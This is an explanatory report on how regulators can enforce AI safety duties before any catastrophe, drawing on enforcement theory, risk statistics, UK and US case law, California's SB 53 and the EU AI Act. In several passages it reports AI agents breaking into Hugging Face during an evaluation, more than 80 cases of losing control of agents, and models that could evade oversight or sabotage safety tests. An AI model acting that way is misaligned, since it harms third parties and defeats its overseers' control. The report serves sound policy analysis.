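# Enforcing safety rules against AI developers before a catastrophe has happened

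## How regulators usually enforce, and what changes when the harm has not happened

Regulatory enforcement is the work officials do to get firms and individuals to obey existing rules. They look for breaches, decide how serious each one is, and make the offender correct it or face a penalty. In some industries, especially banking, they also practise supervision, which means they oversee a firm continuously and have powers to obtain information and discretion in using them.

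Most of these methods were developed to deal with common harms, such as food poisoning, falls from scaffolding and polluted rivers. Legislators have recently begun to apply them to frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are covered by laws aimed at those models. The gravest concern is catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. No AI model has yet caused harm on that scale. Ordinary enforcement depends on past harm in more ways than one might expect, so it is unclear how much of it still works in this case.

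### Complaints, inspections and the enforcement pyramid

For example, a diner might fall ill after a meal and call the town hall. A food inspector visits the restaurant, finds raw chicken stored above the salad, and explains to the owner how to arrange the fridge. If nothing has changed a month later, the owner gets a written warning, then a formal notice with a deadline. An owner who misses the deadline may face a fine or prosecution. An inspector who finds rats in the kitchen will probably skip most of these steps and close the restaurant that afternoon.

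The diner's telephone call is an example of complaint-driven targeting, which means deciding whom to investigate mainly from reports by victims, customers, rivals, insiders or the public. This costs the regulator little because the diner detects the problem for free. The inspector then uses graduated enforcement, which means responding to breaches in steps, from advice and warnings through orders and fines to prosecution or loss of permission to operate.

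Few inspectorates act only when someone calls to report a problem. Malcolm Sparrow's *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design* (2020) describes a common refinement in which an agency that once chose firms or sites routinely, at random or even alphabetically now ranks them by risk and sends inspectors to the riskiest. Sparrow, a former British police officer who teaches regulators at Harvard, also stresses how much the law leaves to officials' discretion. They decide every day where to look, how far to trust a firm, and whether to use the law at all.

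Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two scholars of regulation, drew graduated enforcement as a pyramid, an image still in use. In their best-known version, persuasion forms the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The width of each layer represents how often the regulator uses that measure, so cheap, mild measures are common and severe ones are rare. The regulator normally starts with the mildest measure and moves up when one fails, on the theory that firms cooperate early because they know it can impose harsher penalties. The layers vary from one agency to another.

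According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed official guidance need only correct its failure for the future. But one policy described in the paper lets the regulator use its strongest powers immediately in serious or high-risk cases where the public needs direct protection.

### Harms that stay hidden and harms that have not happened

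Raw chicken can make people ill within days, and they know they are ill. Other harms take longer to appear or are harder to notice. In *The Character of Harms* (2008), Sparrow groups harms by their characteristics rather than by field, such as crime, health or pollution. Two of his groups are relevant here.

Invisible harms are those for which most cases never come to light. Officials can mistake the cases that do surface for the whole problem. The chapter *Invisible harms* (Sparrow, 2010) gives several reasons why cases stay hidden. Fraudsters and embezzlers study the systems that might detect them and learn to avoid them, and the best schemes are never discovered. Victims of domestic violence or blackmail may be unable to report it, or may fear the consequences of doing so. In bribery and drug-dealing, everyone involved takes part more or less by choice, so nobody has a motive to call the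 police.

Catastrophic harms are different. Mathieu Deflem (2009), in a book review for *Contemporary Sociology*, gives their definition as relatively unlikely events that produce enormous numbers of victims, and adds that this combination often puts their control at risk of neglect. Sparrow's later book explains how this neglect comes about. After a disaster the public asks why the government was asleep, but after a long quiet spell people forget why the protections were there and start calling for less red tape. A harm that has never occurred is the extreme case, because no disaster has ever interrupted the quiet spell.

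Invisible harms and catastrophic harms pose separate difficulties for regulators. Officials cannot see the cases of an invisible harm, while a catastrophic harm would be obvious to everyone but has happened rarely or never. A dam regulator mainly has to deal with how rare the cases are, since dams seldom burst but an engineer can walk along one and look for cracks. A fraud regulator mainly has to deal with cases it cannot see.

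AI developers can present both at once, because the catastrophe has not happened and the conditions that could lead to one arise largely inside the company. Suppose a developer has left out a safeguard, meaning any technical or organisational measure meant to stop a failure from causing harm. A customer who uses the model to draft letters has no way of knowing this, or whether anyone tested the model for its ability to help a person make a pathogen, or what the tests found. Sparrow was not writing about AI, but his reasons for silence apply fairly well here. A developer may have commercial reasons to keep a bad result quiet. An employee who knows about it may fear losing their job. A user who gets forbidden help from a model is a willing participant and will not complain.

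*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that, under the European Union's AI Act, authorities have extensive investigative powers. They can demand documentation and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, obtain source code. The EU's AI Office has similar powers over the developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The paper concludes that, because little information about the models is public, responsibility for supervision and enforcement falls almost entirely on the AI Office and the national authorities. Their powers help when they already have a reason to investigate something specific, but do little to help them find that reason.

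### What an enforcer takes from observed harm

In the restaurant case, the sick diner helped the inspectorate in more than one way, most obviously as a complainant with a grievance and enough knowledge to identify the right kitchen. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims, and the people it would kill do not know who they are. Complaints could come only from people who see the danger without having been harmed by it, which for a frontier developer mostly means staff, rivals and outside researchers.

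Past injuries also show an agency where to send its inspectors, and sometimes reveal hazards too specific to have been guessed. Sparrow's *The Character of Harms* describes how Ontario's Electrical Safety Authority analysed deaths and injuries among electricians and in 2005 launched projects on work with 347-volt lighting systems and on certain test meters that tended to explode.

Watching for the warning signs of an accident is harder for a regulator that has no past accidents to study. When Dutch rail authorities set out to reduce the number of trains passing red signals, they knew that a passed signal mattered because analysts had studied derailments and collisions and found that a train had illegally passed a red signal before nearly every one. An AI regulator can propose warning signs of catastrophe, and some will be much better than others, but it has no past catastrophes to check them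 against.

Harm also helps regulators judge how serious a violation is. A restaurant that gives one customer a stomach ache calls for a different response from one that puts twenty in hospital, even if their fridges were equally badly arranged. If nobody has fallen ill, the official has to judge what harm the fridge could have caused, which the owner's lawyer is likely to dispute.

A harm-based sanction applies only once harm has occurred, and its size depends partly on the damage. An act-based sanction punishes dangerous conduct or a missing safeguard whether or not harm follows, so it is available before a catastrophe, but the regulator has to justify the amount without any actual damage to base it on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that regulators find it hard to defend stringent penalties for isolated failures because governance can reduce risk but not eliminate it. In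 practice, the paper argues, firms end up owing something like "due diligence", a standard above reasonable care but below an absolute obligation. Stringent penalties for an isolated failure must be even harder to defend when nobody has been hurt.

Finally, observed harm lets an agency find out whether its own work does any good. This benefit is the least noticed, and losing it may do the most damage over time. In the early 1990s, roughly 25,000 infants a year in the United States went to emergency departments with injuries involving baby-walkers, typically after a fall down stairs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not justify a ban, so it pressed for a revised voluntary standard under which manufacturers made the walkers harder to tip over a top step. By 2005 the figure was 2,600, a drop of almost 90%. Other factors may have contributed, and the raw figures cannot separate their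 effects from the standard's. Still, the Commission had a measure that could have shown the standard wasn't working.

The number of catastrophes caused by AI is zero before enforcement begins and, with luck, will stay zero, so an excellent regulator and a useless one would report the same result. Sparrow (2012), in a short article on public management, notes that citizens expect governments to spot threats "even before much harm is done". He asks how policymakers can justify a budget for prevention over the long term without a catastrophe, and lists this among the questions practitioners are eager for guidance on.

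### What a clean record proves

Several companies have trained powerful models for years and nothing terrible has followed. A developer could argue that this record is some evidence of safety. It is, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

The method is common in medicine, where a surgeon may want to know how dangerous an operation could be when no patient has yet died of it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

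Let *p* be the chance of the event in any one case. The chance of *n* clean cases in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose five frontier developers have each worked for four years without a catastrophe. That makes 20 developer-years, and the rule puts the upper bound at 3/20, or 15% a year for each developer. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for *n* above 30, but solving the equation exactly for 20 gives a similar bound, about 14%.

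The bound is easy to misread. It does not mean that the risk is 15%, or anywhere near it. It means that a risk higher than that would leave so clean a record less than one time in twenty. Lower risks fit the record comfortably, and the trouble is that quite alarming ones fit it too:

| Yearly risk per developer | Chance of 20 clean developer-years | Chance that at least one of five developers causes a catastrophe in a given year |
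|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% | 23% |
| 10% | 12% | 41% |
| 15% | 4% | 56% |

If five developers each ran a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance of four years without one. By the rule of three, showing that the annual risk per developer is below 1% requires 3/0.01, or about 300, developer-years without a catastrophe, which is 60 years for five developers. A 1% risk is not an especially demanding target, because five developers at that level would have about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe within a decade.

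Even these figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the calculation assumes that every developer-year carries the same risk and that developers' outcomes are independent of one another. Neither assumption suits AI. Developers replace their models every few months, and the new ones can do things that the old ones could not. Most people would put the risk from the earliest models far below 15%, with good reason, since those models were too weak to do much, so their clean years reveal little about their successors. If the risk doubled every year, the same four-year record would be consistent with a risk of about 28% per developer in the fourth year. Safeguards might instead have improved faster than capabilities, in which case the old years overstate the danger, but a regulator would have to examine the safeguards to find that out.

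The assumption that developers fail independently is also weak. They use similar training methods and hardware, hire one another's staff and copy one another's ideas, so a flaw in one company's models may well be present in the others. In the extreme case where all five always fail together, the 20 developer-years amount to only four observations, and the bound rises to about 53% a year.

A lack of reported failures also means less if few people were looking for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide for medical researchers, advises anyone faced with "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Nobody would overlook a catastrophe, so the problem there is too few years of observation, but for smaller failures inside a company, detection is the weak point. *Missing data as data* uses burglary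 as an example: if 99% of a population report that they had no burglary, burglary is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of the population is much weaker evidence. A regulator who has heard of no missing safeguards, in an industry where few people could report one, likewise has only weak evidence that missing safeguards are rare.

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before current AI. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini observed that developers of software for the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is as dependable as it needs to be. The requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone knows how to show.

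### The order of the work

An enforcer who cannot wait for harm needs other evidence. Lawmakers and officials must first define a breach that can be proved before anyone is hurt, because otherwise complainants would have nothing to allege and inspectors would not know what to look for. The enforcer can then find out what insiders and other complainants can reveal, and must choose what to inspect where they are silent. Inspectors use records, audits and tests to look for failures that have not injured anyone.

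Regulators will get some evidence without looking for it, from near misses and smaller incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials then have to grade each failure by the harm it could have caused and decide whether it calls for a warning or an order to stop. The penalty comes last, and someone will have to defend its size in court when there is no victim.

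## Defining a breach that can be proved before anyone is hurt

If the law defines the offence as causing deaths, a prosecutor has no case until somebody has died. To allow earlier prosecution, lawmakers have to define the offence by something that exists before anyone is hurt, such as a missing safeguard or a false statement. How they define it also determines how much officials need to know about the danger itself.

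### When the law should step in

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, offers a way to make this choice. It sorts methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when someone takes action, and who takes it. His *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) keeps the same outline and works through examples.

The state can prevent a dangerous act by fencing in a reservoir or refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can use an act-based sanction, such as fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can use a harm-based sanction, which would penalize the hotel only after a fire had caused harm.

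Prevention requires the most knowledge, because officials must be confident that a whole class of acts is bad enough to block before they know what any particular person will do. With an act-based sanction, they can wait to see what someone does, but they still have to judge how dangerous it was. A harm-based sanction requires the least knowledge, because the harm is evidence of danger. In Shavell's example, officials who do not know how often people step on exposed live wires cannot set a sensible fine for leaving one exposed, but they can make the owner pay when someone is hurt.

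He concludes that the less the state knows compared with the people it regulates, the later it should step in. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so this alone would favour waiting until harm occurs.

Waiting for harm before punishing works only if the threat of a penalty deters people, and Shavell's reasoning suggests it may not deter those who own too little to pay for the harm. Suppose an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the act is a bad one. If the law punishes only harm, the person faces a 10% chance of losing, at most, everything they own, which outweighs the benefit only if they own at least 500. A certain fine of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who owns at least 50.

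The gap grows as harms become larger and less likely. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard saves a developer $50 million and creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million, ten times the saving. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it profits by leaving out the safeguard. A fine of more than $50 million would make the omission unprofitable if the company were sure of being caught. If it thought the chance of being caught was one in ten, a fine of more than $500 million would have the same effect.

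Shavell thinks governments regulate cinemas, food producers and nuclear plants before anything goes wrong largely because one accident could cost far more than the owner has. He also notes that harm-based sanctions cost less to enforce, because most dangerous behaviour never hurts anyone and so never leads to a case. For everyday accidents, he guesses that punishing all the dangerous behaviour would multiply the number of cases by at least a thousand. This saving matters much less for frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

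The remaining problem is how officials who know less than the firm can tell which acts to punish. Shavell observes that safety regulators mostly keep to matters they can judge fairly confidently and check easily. They require a hotel to have sprinklers but do not normally regulate how much wood it stores in the basement. Few measures in AI development are as well understood as sprinklers, so lawmakers must either define the offence more broadly or rely on someone else to specify it.

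### Punishing exposure to risk

British law has used a broader offence for half a century. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect their staff, and anyone else their work may affect, from risks to health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. A minister cited these duties when an MP asked about installations that might harbour legionella, the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease, according to *HC Deb 10 March 1989 vol 148 cc38-9W* (1989) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. By November the authorities had charged the Science Museum in London under the Act after an inspection of its water cooling plant, according to *HC Deb 08 November 1989 vol 159 c636W* (1989).

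Inspectors had found the bacteria in two cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings, but nobody had caught the disease. The museum argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in March 1993, ruling that "risk" meant the possibility of danger (XpertHR, *Risk involves no actual danger*). The judges thought that requiring actual danger would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

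So the prosecution proved a dangerous condition without proving an injury. But a case against an AI developer would be harder than the museum case. Legionella had killed people elsewhere, so the court did not have to decide whether the bacterium was dangerous in general. A prosecutor who accused a developer of exposing the public to catastrophic harm would have to show that a safeguard was missing and that its absence mattered, without any earlier catastrophe to cite.

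Later rulings set some limits on the offence. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which concerned a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that the accident itself could show that the employer had exposed him to risk. Lord Hope added that a case without an injury "cannot be dealt with so easily". In a passage quoted by SHP, a trade magazine on workplace safety, he said the prosecutor in such a case has to identify and prove the particular ways in which the employer breached its duty. The risk must also be material, meaning one that a reasonable person would notice and guard against, according to a note on the case by the law firm CMS.

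The Act also helps prosecutors because, once they have shown a risk, section 40 requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. English judges have accepted this as compatible with the right to a fair trial, as the judgment in *Pullen, R (on the application of) v Health & Safety Executive* notes. A similar rule would help an AI regulator, since the developer is the one that knows which other safeguards it considered and what they would have cost.

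### A company's own plan as the standard

Sellafield in Cumbria manages more radioactive waste than any other nuclear facility in the world. The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require the company that runs it to have an approved security plan and comply with it. Martin reports in *Sellafield, UK's largest nuclear site, fined £330,000 for cybersecurity failings* that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prosecuted the company in 2024 for failing to comply with its plan, the regulator's first case under those regulations.

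The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024) sets out the three offences the company admitted. Sellafield had failed to ensure adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its network. It had also failed to arrange the annual checks by an authorised tester that its plan required, which led to one offence for its office computers and another for the systems that run physical equipment. The missed checks are simple to prove, because an authorised tester either examined the systems that year or did not. The charge about adequate protection depends much more on judgment, but Sellafield pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide how much protection would have been adequate.

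None of the charges required an intrusion. The Office for Nuclear Regulation said in *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty to cyber security offences* (June 2024) that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities, and repeated this after sentencing. The *Guardian* had reported that hackers linked to China and Russia had compromised the site, which Sellafield and the government denied. However, according to IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks*, the court heard that a subcontractor had emailed himself 4,000 documents in April 2022, 13 of them classified as "official sensitive", without the transfer being flagged. The prosecution did not have to show that the transfer had hurt anyone.

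The regulator could also explain why the failings mattered. One of its inspectors had noted in 2023 that it might take up to 18 months to restore normal operations after a successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. To prove the breach, though, officials only had to compare what the plan called for with what the company had done.

### Four kinds of duty for AI developers

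Lawmakers can define a developer's breach in at least four ways: by a fixed technical rule, by a general duty to keep risk acceptable, by a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, or by a duty to tell the truth about safety. A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on how it assesses catastrophic risks and which safeguards it will apply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on frameworks and truthfulness. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The EU's AI Act relies more on general duties. Article 55 places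 these on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

**A fixed technical rule** is the easiest to enforce because an enforcer only has to prove that the rule applied and the company did not follow it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples rules requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol and to fine-tune models using human feedback. But a company can comply on paper by running the required test without trying hard to make the model show what it can do, or by running it properly and ignoring dangers that the test does not cover.

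Rules can also become outdated as AI changes. A rule written for chatbots might require developers to check what a model will tell users, but not what it does when it can use tools during testing. The rules in force mostly concern documents. Article 53 of the AI Act, for example, requires developers to keep technical documentation that covers a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. A regulator can easily prove that this documentation is missing, but even complete documentation may describe a badly run test.

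**A general duty to keep risk acceptable** resembles the duty in the Science Museum case. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, ensure adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents. This kind of duty can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But the enforcer has to show what adequate mitigation would have been, and the most knowledgeable witnesses probably work for the developer or its rivals.

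A developer can comply on paper by writing a long risk assessment, with sound methods and careful language, that concludes the remaining risk is acceptable. Officials who disagree have to find the weak step in it. The AI Act helps them a little, because developers that follow neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised European standard must show that they have other adequate means of complying.

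**A duty to publish and follow a safety framework** works more like the Sellafield charges. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they will then apply, and the security of unreleased models. An enforcer has to prove what the company promised in its framework and that it did something else. A 2026 complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex alleged a breach of this type. The enforcer doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and can use the developer's expertise because the developer has already written down which precautions it thinks are necessary.

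The weakness is that the developer also decides how much to promise. A framework that commits the company to "appropriate" measures at its own discretion is very hard to breach, so a company that commits to a specific test by a specific date takes on a legal risk that a vaguer rival avoids. SB 53 also lets developers rewrite their frameworks without anyone's consent, as long as they publish and justify material changes within 30 days. Sellafield, by contrast, had to follow a plan that needed approval. An AI regulator that could reject vague frameworks would remove much of this problem, but it would need staff who could tell a good framework from a bad one.

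**A duty to tell the truth about safety** requires the least technical judgment of the four. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The enforcer therefore has to prove what the company said, that it was materially false or misleading, and usually something about what people inside the company knew at the time. The AI Act allows fines for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

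The Sellafield case shows how useful a duty to tell the truth could be. According to Martin, the company had assured the regulator that it had carried out annual security checks when it had not, although the charges concerned the missing checks, not the false assurance. But a company can comply by saying little and hedging the rest, or by avoiding tests whose results it would not want to describe. A developer that accurately describes poor safeguards also complies, but the public is no safer unless someone acts on the information.

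The four duties work better together. If a framework names a test, officials can check whether the developer ran it and, if the developer publishes the result, whether the account is true. The general duty covers dangers that the framework ignored. The frameworks should probably be strengthened first, because a vague framework requires little specific testing and leaves little to report.

### From principles to rules

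Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Policymakers should also have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's capacity. The requirements should then probably become more specific, although some could be rules from the start.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions their case depends on. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. Schuett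 and colleagues accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

The assumption about regulators seems the weakest. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate may take less knowledge than writing a technical standard for the whole industry, but it still takes a lot, and the developer will dispute the regulator's judgment. Schuett and colleagues say that principles cost more to enforce. A government that adopted the principles but failed to hire the experts would impose broad duties on developers that nobody could enforce. Until it has those experts, officials are more likely to win cases about specific promises and false statements.

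OpenAI has since proposed a more specific rule for itself and its competitors. In August 2026 it called for amendments to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

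The request came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. SB 53 already requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that evade oversight, but it lets each company choose its methods. OpenAI's amendment would turn part of that into a fixed requirement, so a prosecutor could prove that monitoring was absent without waiting for another break-in. But the definition is narrow. It roughly describes the Hugging Face break-in and would not clearly cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests. The amendment would also need to set some standard for the monitoring, because a developer could otherwise satisfy it by running software that almost never raises an alarm.

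### Objections to penalising unobserved harm

Some people think the state should not punish anyone over harms that nobody has observed, partly because the risk may be too speculative to measure. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who say that to put a probability on a catastrophic pandemic, a nuclear war or a takeover by robots "is to mislead ourselves and others", and that we can "talk only in terms of stories". Kay and King were making a point about probabilities, and others use the same premise to argue for more precaution, but a developer's lawyers could use it to argue that a fine based on a story is unjust.

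Another worry is that officials would have arbitrary discretion. Shavell, who supports safety regulation in many fields, explains why the state does not generally punish careless behaviour that hurts nobody. Officials would have to sort the dangerous acts from the rest, and courts "would not know enough to be able to do that". If nobody can say in advance what counts as dangerous, whether a firm is punished may depend on which official reviews its case. Punishing acts rather than harm is also likely to affect more firms. In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski find that in a simple model act-based and harm-based sanctions deter equally well, but more people are punished under act-based sanctions.

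The most politically successful objection has been that safety rules slow innovation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in September 2024, he argued that it was not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and that it might hold back useful innovation. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53.

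Phillips-Robins answers the point about speculation by noting that officials make a judgment even when they decline to state one. He borrows Milton Friedman's argument that people who say they cannot put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway still take the subway to work, so they must think the probability is small. A regulator who leaves a developer alone is likewise acting as if the danger were low. This seems right, but it proves only that some estimate is unavoidable, not that a particular estimate is good enough to support a penalty. Phillips-Robins would have US agencies quantify costs and benefits wherever they can, and also defend their decisions in words, because tiny probabilities of enormous losses can swing the totals too easily.

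American courts have ruled similarly when companies challenge federal agencies. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), an appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol and held that the agency could act against a danger to public health without proving that harm had already occurred. Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a limit on workplace exposure to benzene because the workplace safety agency had not first found a significant risk at existing levels. Under the leading opinion, however, the agency did not need scientific certainty and could err on the side of protection if reputable science supported it.

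Judges who defer to a regulator can also let it do nothing about a risk. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the nuclear regulator assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. In 2024 federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so a legislature that wants officials to act on risk alone would do well to say so in the law.

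All of these cases concern federal agencies, but California's attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing in court. The objections about speculation and discretion are much weaker under that law. A developer that breaks its own published framework, or misleads the public about it, had clear notice that this was prohibited, and the court can find the breach without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. The objections apply much more strongly to a general duty such as Article 55's, where a company may not learn what was adequate until officials have decided that it did too little.

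## What complaints and insiders can reveal

Officials cannot act on a breach they don't know about, even one that would be easy to prove. In most fields they hear about breaches from people outside the agency, and two political scientists have argued that this is usually the better way to find them.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into overseeing federal agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer examines a sample of activities on its own initiative, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups investigate, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that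 Congress preferred fire-alarm oversight and had not neglected its oversight role.

A regulator can look for violations through its own inspections (patrols) or rely on complaints from other people (alarms). Alarms take less effort from the regulator and draw on far more observers than any agency could employ. A patrol sees a small sample and may spend most of its time on things that bother nobody. Complaints can also help officials interpret a vague law by showing them which violations people care about. McCubbins and Schwartz, writing about how Congress oversees agencies, thought that alarms would probably catch more violations than patrols.

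A complaint is useful only if the problem affects someone who notices it, can name the cause, has somewhere to complain, and speaks while there is still time to act. A diner with food poisoning easily meets all these conditions.

### The fertiliser plant in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off tens of tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, reported in 2016 that the company had kept the ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building with no sprinklers.

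Several agencies had visited the plant over the years. The federal workplace safety agency last inspected it in 1985 and fined the company $30 over its storage of anhydrous ammonia, a different fertiliser that is a toxic gas. After a neighbour complained of a lingering ammonia smell in June 2006, Texas's environmental regulator investigated and found that the company had no permit for its ammonia tanks. The federal Environmental Protection Agency fined it $2,300 that year over its risk management plan, which also concerned ammonia. In 2011 federal transport officials inspected how it moved ammonia, which led to a fine of $5,250. The state chemist's office did look at the ammonium nitrate, but mainly at its quality and whether thieves could get at it.

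The neighbour's complaint worked just as McCubbins and Schwartz would have hoped. Ammonia stinks, so a resident could notice it, guess where it came from and call someone. Neighbours would not notice ammonium nitrate in its bin until a fire reached it, so to complain about it they would have had to know what was in the building and how the company stored it. The complaint therefore brought officials to the right site, but because of the ammonia and not the ammonium nitrate.

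Routine inspections did no better. The Chemical Safety Board found that the two main federal programmes for preventing chemical accidents did not include ammonium nitrate in their lists of covered chemicals, so an inspector could check the plant against either programme without considering the substance that exploded. Sending more inspectors with the same instructions would probably not have helped much.

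### Who could complain about an AI developer

A frontier developer's missing safeguard is more like the ammonium nitrate than the ammonia, because the people it endangers have no reason to think it affects them. The closest thing to a victim so far is Hugging Face, a technology company that could monitor its own servers and was therefore much better placed to notice a problem than most of the public.

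Even a developer can find it hard to notice when its agents misbehave. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), in a letter from several states to OpenAI, cited a Reuters report that the company went a week without noticing its agents' attack on Hugging Face. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state said the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, and the state learned the number by questioning the company. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

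A victim may also not know the cause of the harm. A hospital whose computers fail in a cyberattack might never learn that an AI model had found the weakness, let alone that the model's developer had skipped a test.

A complaint has to come before a catastrophe to help prevent it, whereas a diner who complains after a bad meal still protects the next customer. The complaint may have to come in the few weeks between a developer's decision to skip a test and the model's release, or earlier still if the danger arises while the company is using the model internally.

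The people best placed to do this are the developer's own safety staff, who also have the most to lose. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. Even after a public incident, a subpoena and a lawsuit, the state still wants information from insiders. The attorney general's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward because it says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

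### Europe's channels

By August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, people could bring it suspected breaches of the AI Act in three ways. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) sets out who may use each one:

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaints tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the AI Office's authority, but not the duties on general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55 | No |
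| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model | Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff | General-purpose models, and AI systems within the AI Office's remit | Yes |

The exclusion in the first row matters for catastrophic harm because a member of the public who thinks a developer has neglected its Article 55 duties on systemic risk cannot use the public tool to report it. Anyone can still write to the AI Office, but the letter would not count as a complaint under Article 85.

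Companies that build on a model can complain if its developer breaches those duties. They are entitled to technical information about the model and would notice if it were missing or wrong. But, like other customers, they would rarely know how well the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. They also have to sign the complaint, and may be reluctant to accuse a supplier when their product cannot run without its model.

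The whistleblower tool is therefore the most promising of the three. Its secure inbox lets officials ask an anonymous source follow-up questions, which is valuable because a first message is often too vague to act on. Anonymity has limits, though. If only four people at the company knew about a test result, their manager could quickly identify the likely sources.

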